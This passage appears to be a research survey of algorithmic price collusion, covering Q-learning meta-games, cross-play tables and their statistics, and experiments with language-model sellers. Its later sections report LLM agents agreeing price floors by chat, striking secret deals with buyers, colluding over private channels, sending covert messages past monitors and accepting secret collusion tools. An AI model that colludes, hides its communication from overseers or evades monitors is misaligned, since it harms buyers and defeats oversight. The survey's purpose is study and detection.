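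Carissimo and colleagues want the law, which now focuses on explicit agreements, to judge firms by whether each tuned its algorithm for its own profit rather than by whether they communicated. Their argument is strongest for internet platforms that distribute pricing software to the sellers who compete on them, because one company then chooses the algorithms for competing sellers and may profit from high prices.

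They also propose a screening test based on prices alone. Noisy, similar and low prices would be consistent with separate tuning, while steady high prices would count as evidence of joint design. In Lee's experiments, Gemini and Claude sellers settled on steady high prices although nobody had tuned them to each other, so the test would wrongly flag them. The test is plausible only for markets where the sellers are known to use Q-learning.

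Other choices of software can produce high prices in equilibrium. Hillenbrand and colleagues analysed a two-seller market in which firms choose among 67,068 pricing rules, with whole-number prices from 2 to 10. Every price above 2 can be an equilibrium if both firms use a suitable rule. Under one such rule, a firm keeps its price while it holds the Buy Box (the offer that an online marketplace shows buyers by default) and matches its rival's price after losing it. Firms choosing separately could therefore collude, but they might not find the right rules, because only 67 of the 67,068 support these equilibria.

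*Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) describes a form of cooperation that survives while the agents keep exploring and learning, so constant exploration does not rule out collusion either. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) analyses a different class of learning rules in a market where firms choose quantities. If the firms are patient, remember enough and can observe one another accurately, suitable settings ensure that each firm earns more than its competitive profit in every long-run outcome. The question remains whether separate firms would choose those settings.

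### Slow learning as a choice

Firms that choose their algorithms separately can also prolong high prices when collusion is impossible in the long run. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026) study two firms whose algorithms gradually move towards the more profitable of two prices. Each firm chooses only how fast its algorithm learns. The low price always earns more, so the market eventually becomes competitive.

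In their numerical example, the profits are:

| | Rival charges the high price | Rival charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges the high price | 8 | −3 |
| Firm charges the low price | 9 | −1 |

A firm gains 1 by moving to the low price if its rival's price is high, and 2 if its rival's price is low. A firm that learns fast cuts its price sooner, which gives its rival a stronger reason to cut too. The fast learner then loses the profit it was making while the rival's price was still high. If both algorithms start by charging the high price 90% of the time, the equilibrium learning speed is about 0.48, and high prices last about twice as long as they would if both firms chose a speed of 1.

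If switching to the low price gains a seller more against a high-price rival than against a low-price one, the seller always benefits from learning faster. The standard market has the opposite pattern, so it resembles the slow-learning example. When only the competitive and monopoly prices are available, switching to the low price gains 0.03 against a high-price rival and 0.10 against a low-price one. This pattern alone does not guarantee a slow-learning equilibrium, because Askenazi-Golan and colleagues need a further condition to prove that one exists.

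### Choosing among trained agents

In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang let each firm choose a trained agent and decide how fast it will keep learning once it meets its rival. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learning agents in the standard two-seller market, using the same settings for both agents in a pair but varying them between pairs.

The agents then played against other agents for 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes. If a draw matched an agent with itself or with its own training partner, the researchers drew again. Any collusion therefore had to persist despite a change of partner, which usually makes high prices collapse.

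The researchers sorted the agents by two measures. *Paired cooperativeness* is the discounted profit that an agent earns with its training partner, averaged over every pair of starting prices. *Cooperative robustness* compares what the agent and a rival earn when the rival plays the most profitable strategy against it. If several strategies tie, the measure uses the one that hurts the agent most.

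They illustrate the measures with familiar strategies from the repeated prisoner's dilemma:

| Strategy | Value with its training partner | Value against a best-responding rival |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat (trained with always cooperate) | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift (trained with itself) | 58.3 | 11.8 |
| Always cooperate (trained with tit-for-tat) | 57.8 | 11.6 |

All three look equally cooperative in training, but only tit-for-tat gives a rival no reason to exploit it. The best response to win-stay, lose-shift earns the rival less than 2% more than cooperating would, but win-stay, lose-shift loses 80% of its value. A strategy can therefore have a low robustness score even when a rival would gain very little by exploiting it.

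The pricing agents fell into three categories:

| Category | Profit with training partner | Profit against best-responding rival |
|---|---|---|
| Less colluding | Bottom third | Middle third |
| Colluding | Top third | Bottom third |
| Robustly colluding | Top third | Top third |

Firms could combine each category with a learning rate of 0.5, 0.05 or 0.005. They could also choose a randomly filled table with a learning rate of 0.5, for a total of ten options.

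### What firms would choose

When the firms had equal costs, both firms used colluding agents with the fastest learning rate in one equilibrium, and these pairs reached a collusion index of about 0.70. In another equilibrium, each firm used this type of agent about half the time and a robustly colluding agent otherwise, and the index was about 0.50. Pairs that had trained together scored above 0.80.

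Agents that started with random tables show why a matched test can mislead. Two of them earned 0.29 each per round, more than any other option earned when paired with itself. But a firm that switched to a colluding, fast-learning agent would earn 0.31 and leave its rival with 0.27. Like the two Holders, the original pair therefore colludes only while neither firm switches.

The headline figures of 0.50 and 0.70 come from averages over 100 rounds at a time. Profits over the whole run were lower, probably because the agents needed time to adjust to their new partners. The published payoffs allow a rough calculation of the whole-run index, which could be off by about 0.04 because of rounding:

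| Conditions | Agents in equilibrium | Index over the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Equal costs | Colluding, fast learning | 0.50 |
| Equal costs (another equilibrium) | Colluding and robustly colluding | 0.36 |
| Equal costs, only 3,000 rounds | Mostly robustly colluding, slow learning | 0.19 |
| Equal costs, firms also choose starting values | Robustly colluding, less optimistic | 0.24 |
| Unequal costs | High-cost firm mostly robustly colluding, low-cost firm less colluding | 0.28 |

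The fourth row seriously qualifies the main result. In the first three rows, the researchers rescaled each agent's table so that its highest value matched full collusion. As in the earlier rematching tests, these optimistic values probably help agents return to high prices. When firms could also choose values halfway between competition and collusion, the equilibrium contained only agents with the halfway values. The optimistic agents did well with one another but lost money to the cautious ones.

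With unequal costs (1 and 0.8), Luo and colleagues conclude that collusion no longer persists, although both firms still earned somewhat more than under competition. Most of the gain went to the low-cost firm, which chose less collusive agents and earned about 0.36 per round instead of 0.31. The high-cost firm earned 0.19 instead of 0.17. By contrast, Calvano and colleagues found an index of 0.76 under matched settings, with an even larger cost difference.

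Firms did not need to choose exactly the same learning rate to collude. In a test with rates from 0.3 to 0.7, the equilibrium mixed robustly colluding agents with rates of 0.3 and 0.5, and the index was still about 0.40. This weakens the claim that only jointly tuned agents collude, at least in this setting.

### Regret against an equilibrium mix

To rank the options, Luo and colleagues need to assume something about which rivals a firm will meet. One score treats every option as equally likely. Another, called regret, assumes that rivals choose according to an equilibrium mix $\sigma^*$. The regret of option $m$ is

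$$\text{regret}(m) = \pi(\sigma^*,\sigma^*) - \pi(m,\sigma^*)$$

This is the profit a firm gives up by using $m$ instead of choosing from the mix. If there are several equilibria, the researchers use the one that spreads the choices most widely.

The two scores can conflict. When firms could choose their starting values, the optimistic colluding agent with fast learning had the best average result against all rivals, but its regret was 0.010 per round, or about 9% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. Its average was high because it did well against algorithms that a well-informed firm would not choose. Regret is more relevant if firms choose carefully, but neither score weights rivals by their market share.

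### Bandit algorithms and language models

Luo and colleagues repeated the exercise with upper confidence bound (UCB) agents, a type of bandit algorithm. A UCB agent takes the average profit from each price, adds a bonus that is larger for prices it has rarely tried, and charges the price with the highest total. Each agent kept separate averages for every pair of last-round prices. In the equilibria, these agents earned about 0.30 per round, which corresponds to an index of about 0.67 over the whole run, higher than in any of the Q-learning equilibria.

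But the UCB agents were also easier to exploit. When the researchers added one Q-learning option, the agent with a random table, firms chose it 48% of the time in the new equilibrium, even though it had been one of the weaker choices among Q-learners. An equilibrium within one family of algorithms may therefore not hold when firms can also choose from another.

When firms used language models, each chose an advice prompt and a record of earlier play to show its model. Luo and colleagues focused on GPT-5-mini because GPT-5-nano usually moved immediately to the competitive price, whatever its rival did. They selected six combinations of prompt and record and ran each pairing 40 times, with 50 rounds per run and only four possible prices.

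For two of the six, it was an equilibrium for both sellers to choose the same one. One was given a record of play against tit-for-tat and advised to predict its rival's strategy and respond as profitably as possible. The other was given a record of play against a robustly colluding Q-learning agent, but no advice. Each earned between 0.29 and 0.31 per round against itself and against the other, for an index of roughly 0.6 to 0.75. With neither advice nor a record, GPT-5-mini earned only 0.23 against itself, close to the competitive profit of 0.22.

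The version trained on tit-for-tat could also restore high prices with certain rivals after a long spell of competition, by repeatedly trying a high price until they joined in. The other successful version returned to competition as soon as its rival undercut it.

These results show that a firm could profit from giving its model a cooperative history, without any agreement with its rival. They are weaker evidence that firms would do so, because the researchers chose which histories to offer. The researchers also warned the models in the prompt against always undercutting, because it could start a price war. With so few runs, the regret figures are uncertain by about 0.008 per round, compared with a gap of 0.115 between competitive and monopoly profit.

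### Why one study finds collusion and the other barely does

Both studies let firms choose separately, but they gave them very different options:

| | Carissimo and colleagues | Luo and colleagues (Q-learning) |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's choice | Three learning settings | A trained agent and its learning rate |
| Training before the contest | None | Unlimited and free |
| What the agent remembers | Rival's last price | Both sellers' last prices |
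| Discount factor | Chosen by the firm (0.22 in equilibrium) | 0.95 |
| Profit gain from undercutting the monopoly price | 78% | 21% |
| Length of contest | 40,000 rounds | 10,000 rounds |

The most important difference is probably how the two studies treat training. The agents of Carissimo and colleagues begin with no experience and lose profit with every mistake, so a firm that tries to learn to cooperate may be exploited before it benefits. Luo and colleagues' firms start with agents that have already learned to collude with another agent and only need to re-establish high prices with a new partner.

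Limited memory also makes collusion harder. An agent that remembers only its rival's last price can play tit-for-tat but not win-stay, lose-shift, which depends on whether the two sellers' last prices matched. Win-stay, lose-shift was the most common collusive strategy in the two-price simulations of den Boer and colleagues. The much larger reward for undercutting makes collusion harder still.

Luo and colleagues' result weakens the claim that algorithms collude only if their designers do. A firm can train an agent against a copy, deploy it against an unfamiliar one and still profit from high prices. But the equilibrium depends on a short list of options. The agents in the most collusive Q-learning equilibrium come from the least robust category, and the list included no program designed specifically to exploit them. Fast learning gives them some protection, but nobody has tested whether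 that would be enough against such a program.

Carissimo and colleagues searched far more combinations, but all within one simple family of algorithms. Neither study let a firm choose a different kind of algorithm from its rival's, except for the single Q-learning option added to the UCB agents. A meta-game that offered trained Q-learners, bandit algorithms, language models and algorithms built to undercut rivals together would be a much harder test of whether collusion survives when each firm chooses its own algorithm.

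## Cross-play tables and how to average over pairings

To work out which algorithms firms would choose, researchers need to know how each one performs against every other. A cross-play table holds these results, with one row and one column for each agent. The cell in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the outcome when agent $i$ meets agent $j$. The diagonal, where each agent meets itself, contains the self-play results. A study of same-model markets fills in only the diagonal.

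Pricing studies need a table of prices as well as one of profits, and the profit table needs an entry for each seller.

### Agents that overfit to their partners

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, built these tables to measure how far agents adapt to one partner. They repeated the same training several times and changed only the random seed. They then matched player 1 from each run with player 2 from every run, for 100 games per cell. If $\bar{D}$ is the average of the diagonal and $\bar{O}$ the average of the other cells, the proportional loss from changing partners is

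$$R_- = \frac{\bar{D}-\bar{O}}{\bar{D}}$$

In a simple game of laser tag, two agents that had trained together scored 30.44 between them, compared with 20.03 for two that had not, a loss of 34%. On a larger map, where the agents saw less of their surroundings, the loss was 72%. In a game of gathering apples, which required no coordination, the loss was 0.3%. Training with a single partner therefore does not always make an agent dependent on that partner.

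Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "cross-play" in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. They studied Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another hints. They trained 12 agents with each of four methods and paired agents trained by the same method. Agents trained by the basic method averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their usual partner and 2.52 with the others. In one mismatched pair, an agent gave a hint that meant "discard your first card", and its partner read it as "play your second card".

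Their remedy, other-play, relabels the card colours at random for each agent during training, so that a pair cannot rely on arbitrary colour codes. Adding it to the basic method raised the cross-play score to 15.32 and left the self-play score at 23.93. Across all four methods, self-play scores differed by less than 0.2 points while cross-play scores ranged from 2.52 to 22.07, so the self-play scores on the diagonal could not be used to identify which agents would work well with partners they had not trained with.

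Agents from different seeds still share their code, whereas real developers would write their own. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* They wrote 22 versions of other-play that differed in technical details, and trained eight agents with each to play the cooperative game Yokai. After discarding 11 versions that played badly even in self-play, they found almost no difference between pairs of agents from the same version, which averaged 4.89, and pairs from different versions, which averaged 4.85.

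This is only mildly reassuring about the rematching tests of Q-learning sellers, most of which also changed little besides the random seed. Other-play is designed to train agents that work well with unfamiliar partners, and Wolski and colleagues list Q-learning among the cases that nobody has checked.

### Seven learners in one market

Bichler and colleagues tested every pairing of seven standard learning algorithms in their market with identical products. This gave 28 pairs, seven of them self-play and 21 mixed. Each pair ran with ten seeds for ten million rounds, and the results cover the last 250 rounds. The price index is 0 at cost and 1 at the most that buyers will pay, and values up to 0.10 count as competitive.

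Of the 28 markets, 25 ended in the competitive range. The three exceptions involve UCB (the bandit algorithm that favours rarely tried prices), PPO (a reinforcement learner that gradually adjusts its pricing policy to raise total profit) and weighted fictitious play (which chooses the best response to a weighted record of its rival's past prices).

| | UCB | PPO | Weighted fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|
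| UCB | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.10 or less |
| PPO | 0.25 | 0.10 or less | 0.46 |
| Weighted fictitious play | 0.10 or less | 0.46 | 0.10 or less |

UCB keeps prices near the ceiling against its own copy, but its price falls to 0.25 against PPO and to the competitive range against the other five algorithms. All six of those algorithms compete against their own copies, yet prices are high when PPO and weighted fictitious play face each other. A study of the diagonal alone would miss both results from mixed pairings.

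Punishment cannot explain the UCB result, because these agents learned only from their own profits. Each could have gained about 108 a round by switching to its best fixed price, in a market with a total monopoly profit of 260. Neither did, and one likely reason is that UCB makes no random choices once it has tried every price. Two copies with similar records tend to change price together and rarely find out what undercutting would earn, but pairing UCB with a different algorithm breaks that pattern.

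The table also depends on when the researchers record prices. Some of the algorithms use the rival's price to work out what each of their other possible prices would have earned. Pairs in which both algorithms did this settled within 10,000 rounds, while pairs in which neither did took a median of about 640,000 rounds, or 73 years at one price change an hour. A table for the first few thousand rounds would show more high prices.

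### An average needs a distribution of partners

Suppose a rival uses algorithm $j$ with probability $w_j$, and $\Delta_{ij}$ is the index when algorithms $i$ and $j$ meet. The expected index for a market in which one seller uses algorithm $i$ is

$$\bar{\Delta}_i = \sum_j w_j\,\Delta_{ij}$$

How collusive UCB is depends on its rivals. Its average is 0.93 if every rival also uses UCB, and 0.59 if half use UCB and half use PPO. If all seven algorithms are equally common among rivals, the average is between 0.17 and 0.24, depending on where in the competitive range the remaining cells lie. Among rivals that use neither UCB nor PPO, it is at most 0.10.

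To average over all two-seller markets, both sellers have to vary. If they choose independently, a market pairs $i$ with $j$ with probability $w_i w_j$, and the overall average is

$$\bar{\Delta} = \sum_i\sum_j w_i w_j\,\Delta_{ij}$$

The chance that two sellers use the same model is the part of this sum that lies on the diagonal:

$$P(\text{same model}) = \sum_i w_i^2$$

Economists use the same sum of squared shares to measure how concentrated an industry is. If four models are equally popular, the sum is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, so self-play results apply to a quarter of two-seller markets. If one model has 70% of users and the other three have 10% each, the sum is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52, so they apply to about half.

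The next table applies the formulas to a population that uses only UCB and PPO. It sets PPO's self-play index at 0.05, the middle of the competitive range. The third column is the average of the two self-play results weighted by market share, which a researcher with only the diagonal might use.

| Share using UCB | Chance that both sellers use the same algorithm | Average from self-play alone | Average over all markets |
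|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| 10% | 82% | 0.14 | 0.09 |

If two sellers choose their pricing algorithms independently, they use the same one with probability $\sum_i w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the share of sellers using algorithm $i$. Self-play is therefore a fair guide to market outcomes when one algorithm dominates, but a poor one when several are common. If a common supplier provides both sellers with the same algorithm in a fraction $c$ of markets, and sellers elsewhere choose independently, the probability of a match rises to $c + (1-c)\sum_i w_i^2$. With four equally popular algorithms and $c = 0.3$, it is 47.5% instead of 25%.

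### Markets with more than two sellers

A table of pairs is not enough for larger markets. With $k$ models and $n$ interchangeable sellers, the number of possible compositions is

$$\binom{n+k-1}{n}$$

Four sellers choosing among four models can form 35 different combinations. Lee tested 11 of them, leaving out every market with exactly three copies of one model, or with two copies of one model and one each of two others. The last two columns show how common each type of market would be if sellers chose their models independently.

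| Models in the market | Possible compositions | Tested by Lee | Share of markets, equal popularity | Share of markets, one model at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four of one | 4 | 4 | 1.6% | 24.0% |
| Three of one, one of another | 12 | 0 | 18.8% | 42.2% |
| Two of one, two of another | 6 | 6 | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Two of one, one each of two others | 12 | 0 | 56.3% | 23.0% |
| One of each | 1 | 1 | 9.4% | 1.7% |

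If the models were equally popular, the 24 untested compositions would make up 75% of markets, and same-model markets, the usual subject of collusion experiments, would make up fewer than one in 60. If one model had a 70% share, the untested compositions would make up 65% of markets.

Even among the compositions Lee tested, the average depends on the weights. The mixed markets average 0.31 when each composition counts equally. If the models were equally popular, the market containing all four would occur four times as often as any particular two-model market, and weighting by these frequencies lowers the average to about 0.23.

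Researchers also cannot safely fill the gaps by extrapolating from smaller markets or simpler mixtures. Lee's market with all four models contains every two-model pairing once, yet it was much less collusive than the average two-model market. A similar problem appears in Hanabi, where *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) tested teams of three. A mixed team could have two copies of one agent and one of another, or three different agents. Agents trained with other-play scored 23.98 in self-play and 17.36 in mixed teams, a bigger loss than in the two-player game.

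### Ways to choose the pairings

Researchers who cannot run every market have to decide which ones to run and how much weight to give each. The main options estimate different quantities.

| Method | What it estimates | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | The outcome of every listed pairing | Rises steeply with the number of models and sellers | Gives no overall figure without weights |
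| Random sampling | The average over a specified population of markets | Fixed in advance, however many models there are | Rare pairings get few runs or none |
| Weighting by use | What buyers face now | Requires data on which competitors use which software | Shares change, and competitors may not choose independently |
| Equilibrium weighting | What buyers would face if firms chose software for profit | Requires a full profit table and a search for equilibria | Several equilibria may exist, and each depends on the options |
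| Worst case | The worst outcome that any partner could cause | Requires a search over partners | The partner may never occur in practice |

A full table is practical for standard learners but soon takes a lot of computation for language models. Each of Lee's compositions took 16,000 model calls, so all 35 would take 560,000. Seven models in four seats would form 210 compositions and need about 3.4 million calls, even without varying the prompt. Bichler and colleagues consider a complete design infeasible for language-model sellers because the sellers' interfaces also vary, but warn that testing against a single opponent is insufficient.

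Random sampling avoids this growth. For each run, the researcher draws every seller's model at random, weighted by the models' assumed popularity. In Lee's experiment, the index varied across runs with a standard deviation of roughly 0.6. If randomly drawn markets varied as much, the same 220 runs would estimate the population average to within about 0.08. Estimates for any one composition would be much less precise, because 35 equally likely compositions would get only about six runs each. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* uses random sampling only in part. Its authors chose the categories of agents but drew trained agents at random from each, so the results do not depend on one hand-picked agent.

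Some recent evaluations of language-model agents take the simpler approach of choosing a short list of partners. *EpiAgent* (2026), which trains agents through self-play for games including a simple form of poker, reports an equally weighted average over five opponents. This weighting assumes that an agent is equally likely to meet each opponent. Adding a near-duplicate of one opponent would change the average even though the agent had not changed.

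Testing a model in self-play rather than against a pool of opponents can reverse the conclusion about how well it plays. *SocialGym* (2026) tested language models in games with hidden roles, such as Werewolf, in which a minority of players try to avoid detection by the rest. As werewolves, GPT-5-mini players won 89% of games against the other models in the tournament but only 37% against copies of themselves. Both figures are correct, but neither measures how often the model would win against a different set of opponents.

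A single mixed pairing is even harder to generalise from. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), language models played Hanabi in teams of one Grok 3 Mini agent and one to four o4-mini agents. In teams of their own copies, the two models averaged 14.9 and 11.3. The mixed teams scored in between, without the collapse that Hu and colleagues saw among agents trained by self-play. In pricing, mixed results do not reliably fall in between, since Lee's market with Gemini and Claude was more collusive than a market with only Gemini or only Claude.

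Weighting pairings by use is the natural way to estimate current harm to consumers. The weights should reflect how much buyers spend in each kind of market, because one algorithm may be common among small sellers and another among large ones. Equilibrium weighting accounts for what firms might switch to, but adding a single option can change the equilibrium mix, as happened in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* when the UCB agents faced one kind of Q-learner.

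The worst case for a firm is a partner that exploits its software, as in the robustness scores of *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, but the worst case for buyers is the partner that leads to the highest price. That partner need not be a copy of the same algorithm. PPO's highest price came from its market with weighted fictitious play, so a regulator that tested PPO only against a copy of itself would have found no problem.

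The highest of several estimates also tends to be too high. Given the variation between runs that Lee found, the average over 20 runs of each composition has a typical error of about 0.10. If seven partners all led to the same true index, the highest estimate would exceed it by about 0.14 on average. Repeating the worst pairing with fresh runs would correct for this.

### How many independent results a table contains

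The thousands of prices in a long run provide little independent evidence. Lee divided each run into three blocks of 50 rounds and compared the index across blocks. Differences between runs accounted for 75% to 99% of the variation, depending on the composition. When that share is 90%, three blocks from one run contain about as much information as 1.07 independent runs. Lee therefore counts each run once, since treating the last 50 rounds as 50 separate results would make the margin of error up to seven times too small.

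The number of runs is especially important because outcomes often fall into distinct clusters. If one run in five ends with high prices, a researcher who does five runs has a 33% chance of seeing no high prices. With 20 runs, the chance is about 1%.

A further problem with trained agents is that the same agent can appear in many cells, so the results are far from independent. Eight agents form 28 mixed pairs, and if three of the agents are weak, 18 of those pairs include at least one of them. Wolski and colleagues therefore use each agent in only one pairing per version when they calculate margins of error. The rematching test of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso has less of this problem because it spread 2,000 matchings over 2,048 agents, or about two per agent.

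Results are also linked when they share a baseline. For example, Lee's 20 Claude-only runs were part of the baseline for four mixtures. If those runs happened to be unusually collusive, all four mixtures would seem to reduce collusion more than they did.

Large tables also produce false discoveries. If mixing had no effect in any of the 21 mixed pairs in a seven-agent table, independent tests at the 5% level would still have a 66% chance of producing at least one significant result. The Holm correction, which Lee used, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Correcting for all 31 possible mixed compositions instead of seven would have raised Lee's smallest corrected p-value in the main test from about 0.12 to 0.53.

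Filling in more of the table makes it harder to establish an effect in any one cell, unless each cell also gets more runs. A researcher who mainly wants to know whether mixing models lowers prices can avoid most of this problem by fixing the weights in advance and comparing only the weighted average price in mixed markets with that in same-model markets.

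## Collusion experiments in which agents can send messages

In the markets described so far, sellers could coordinate only through their prices. If they can also exchange messages, one seller can propose a price and the others can accept it, which makes the collusion explicit instead of tacit.

Messages might also make the choice of partner less important. Q-learning agents from separate training runs did badly together because each had learned a different way of returning to high prices. Language models from different providers don't have this problem if one of them can name a price in English, though they may still differ in how willing they are to propose a deal or keep to it. Covert messages are harder to use because the sender and receiver must both understand the hidden meaning.

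### Price floors agreed by chat

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, by the developer lechmazur, adds a chat channel to the auction benchmark *BAZAAR* (2025). All six participants in each auction were language models, three buying and three selling over eight rounds. They could see past trades but not their rivals' current offers. Each trade took place at the midpoint between the buyer's bid and the seller's asking price. Each agent received a prompt with instructions to maximise its profit and an explanation of how to send messages, but no suggestions about what to write.

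Sellers used the chat to propose minimum prices and to take turns winning trades. In a variant that blocked messages between sellers, some made private deals with a buyer instead. One Claude Opus 4 seller repeatedly agreed with a buyer that it would ask for 40 and the buyer would bid 64. The low asking price put the seller ahead of its rivals, and the high bid raised the price to 52.

OpenAI's o3 read the logs and rated the illegality of each model's conduct on a ten-point scale. The share of games rated 7 or higher ranged from 19% for Grok 3 to 75% for Grok 4. DeepSeek's two models differed almost as much, at 26% and 71%.

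The post does not list which models played together, but at least some games were probably mixed. The same game number appears under both Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Grok suggested that the three sellers ask for 67, 68 and 68, and Gemini suggested 65, 66 and 67. If this was one game, two models from different providers proposed the same kind of cartel without any joint training.

Each percentage is an average over an unstated mix of partners, so it does not show how much a model would collude with copies of itself. For example, a model that never proposes a price floor but always accepts one would get a high rating among models that make proposals and a low one among its own copies.

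The ratings are also limited because they measure what agents wrote rather than how far prices rose, and because o3, which produced them, was one of the models under test. The published excerpts attribute nearly the same message in one game to both Qwen3 and Grok 3, so o3 may sometimes have confused the players. The original benchmark, which had no chat, is a poor control because its auctions had eight agents and lasted 30 rounds.

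### GPT-4.1 and Claude in a double auction

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) states exactly who was paired with whom. The market had five buyers and five sellers, all language models, and lasted 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, and each agent could trade one lot per round. Each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers.

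The researchers first compared GPT-4.1 sellers with and without chat, in 10 sessions each. They then kept the chat and varied the sellers' models. The table's last column is a rough estimate, calculated as total profit divided by average profit per lot.

| Sellers | Buyers | Chat | Average price (95% interval) | Sellers' total profit (95% interval) | Lots sold, of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | No | 87.71 (86.18–89.69) | 613 (385–919) | 79 |
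| Five GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | Yes | 90.52 (88.06–92.87) | 451 (381–521) | 43 |
| Five GPT-4.1 | Both models | Yes | 91.44 (89.57–93.22) | 603 (474–746) | 53 |
| Three GPT-4.1, two Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Both models | Yes | 89.37 (87.82–90.97) | 638 (452–812) | 68 |
| Five Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Both models | Yes | 88.63 (86.33–90.97) | 536 (463–613) | 62 |

When the sellers could chat, their reasoning showed more coordination and their asking prices moved closer together. They also seem to have earned less, because they held out for prices that buyers often refused.

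The mixed group's price was about $0.95 below the average of the two same-model groups, weighted three to two, but its profit was about 62 above that average. Both gaps are small compared with the uncertainty. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that mixed groups are not always less prone to collusion, but the data are equally consistent with mixing having no effect. They tested only one mixture and do not report how its profit was split between the GPT-4.1 and Claude sellers.

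The buyers' model may also matter. Five GPT-4.1 sellers with chat earned 451 when the buyers were also GPT-4.1 and 603 when some buyers were Claude. That gap is larger than any gap between the three groups of sellers, though it too could be due to chance.

Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price, but this market has no single competitive price. There are as many buyers as sellers, so everyone who wants to trade can do so at any price between $80 and $100. A price above $90 therefore shows that sellers got the larger share of the gains, which could come from tough bargaining as well as collusion.

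Pressure from management had a clearer effect than the choice of model. A message from the chief executive threatening to shut down sellers with poor margins raised the average price for GPT-4.1 sellers to $96.26. A monitor that read the sellers' messages and restricted them after signs of collusion lowered it to $86.24. With both, the average was $96.16, about the same as with the chief executive's message alone.

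### How often sellers can talk

An agreement may also need repeated communication to last. Lee and Hoffman (2025), in *How much you talk matters*, let groups of people text one another before every round, or only before every second, third, fourth or fifth round. All the groups tried to raise the price after texting, but only those that could text before every round kept it high.

Jun Yeong Lee repeated this experiment with language models and published the data as *Bertrand_AI* (2026). Half the groups had three Gemini 2.5 Flash sellers, and the other half had one seller each from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. There were 20 groups of each type in each of six communication conditions, so the dataset covers 240 groups over 30 rounds.

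This design could show whether sellers from different providers need to talk more often to collude than copies of the same model do, but the dataset's description doesn't answer this because it gives no average prices or profits. Researchers could test this by averaging the market price over the 20 groups in each condition and comparing how quickly it falls in each type of group as messages become rarer.

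Even a clear price difference between the mixed groups and the Gemini groups would be hard to interpret, because the experiment has no groups of three Claude sellers or three GPT-4o sellers. If the mixed groups charged less, the cause could be the mixture, or Claude or GPT-4o could charge less regardless of which models it is grouped with.

The stated dates also don't fit the models. According to the description, the simulations ran in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model in Agrawal and colleagues' auctions, dates from February 2025, so version 4.6 is very unlikely to have existed two months later. The year may be a typo for 2026, which would fit the publication date of May 2026. If the model name is wrong instead, it is uncertain which models were in the mixed groups.

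### Private channels inside a cooperating team

Agents on the same team can also collude, if some of them pursue a goal of their own at the team's expense. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) audited 19 models for such collusion. Teams of agents divided up things such as software tasks, hospital patients or meeting times. The researchers gave two randomly chosen members a private channel, without telling them to collude, and compared the results with those of teams that had only a public channel.

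They measured actions through regret, which is the extra reward an agent could have earned by choosing its best action while everyone else's stayed the same. The pair's advantage is

$$\text{advantage} = \bar{\delta}_{\text{others}} - \bar{\delta}_{\text{pair}}$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ is average regret. If the others missed out on 5 points each and the pair on 2 each, the advantage is 3. A language model also rated the conversations for signs of collusion, from 0 to 5.

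The private channel changed what agents wrote more than what they did. The conversation rating rose by 0.51 on average (95% interval 0.35 to 0.71). The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no real gain. The advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, compared with the nine or ten expected by chance. It rose in 15 when the prompt told the pair to maximise their joint reward.

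Nakamura and colleagues then reran GPT-4.1 mini, which had shown a large gain, with 50 random seeds instead of 10. The pair's advantage rose by 2.18 (0.07 to 4.30). The researchers call this result exploratory because they picked the model for its earlier score.

Most of the experiments used the same model for the whole team, and Nakamura and colleagues leave mixed teams to future work. A model's score therefore depends on its teammates as well as on the pair, as in Lin and colleagues' same-model markets. Changing only the pair while keeping the teammates fixed would separate the two effects, and pairing different models would show whether the gain depends on similarity.

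The agents had different roles, which affected whether they achieved their hidden goals. In the hospital task, pairs or groups that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually succeeded, while groups of only department agents often failed because they controlled too little.

In one test of countermeasures, Nakamura and colleagues told pairs of GPT-5.4 mini agents to collude and had another copy of the same model read the private channel and report collusion to the whole team. The pair's advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42 across 40 matched runs. The test does not show whether a monitor from another provider would do better or worse.

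### Covert messages between copies

A covert message looks innocent to an observer but carries a second meaning for its receiver. The founding study, *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024), considers language-model agents that send and receive such messages while a separate monitor observes them. It reports that the ability to communicate covertly was limited at the time but grew with general capability. In its formal model, the agents can be copies of one another or different.

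Nakamura and colleagues also cite work by Mathew and others, who trained senders and receivers as pairs. Agrawal and colleagues describe the result of that work as evidence that training pressure can encourage subtle collusion. Joint training lets the two agents adapt to each other, as the original Q-learning experiments did.

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered 12 models secret tools for colluding in two games. Ten accepted at least 98% of the time, even when the offer called the tools unfair. These rates measure willingness to collude in secret. They don't show how well an agent would then coordinate with a partner of any kind, because accepting is one agent's decision.

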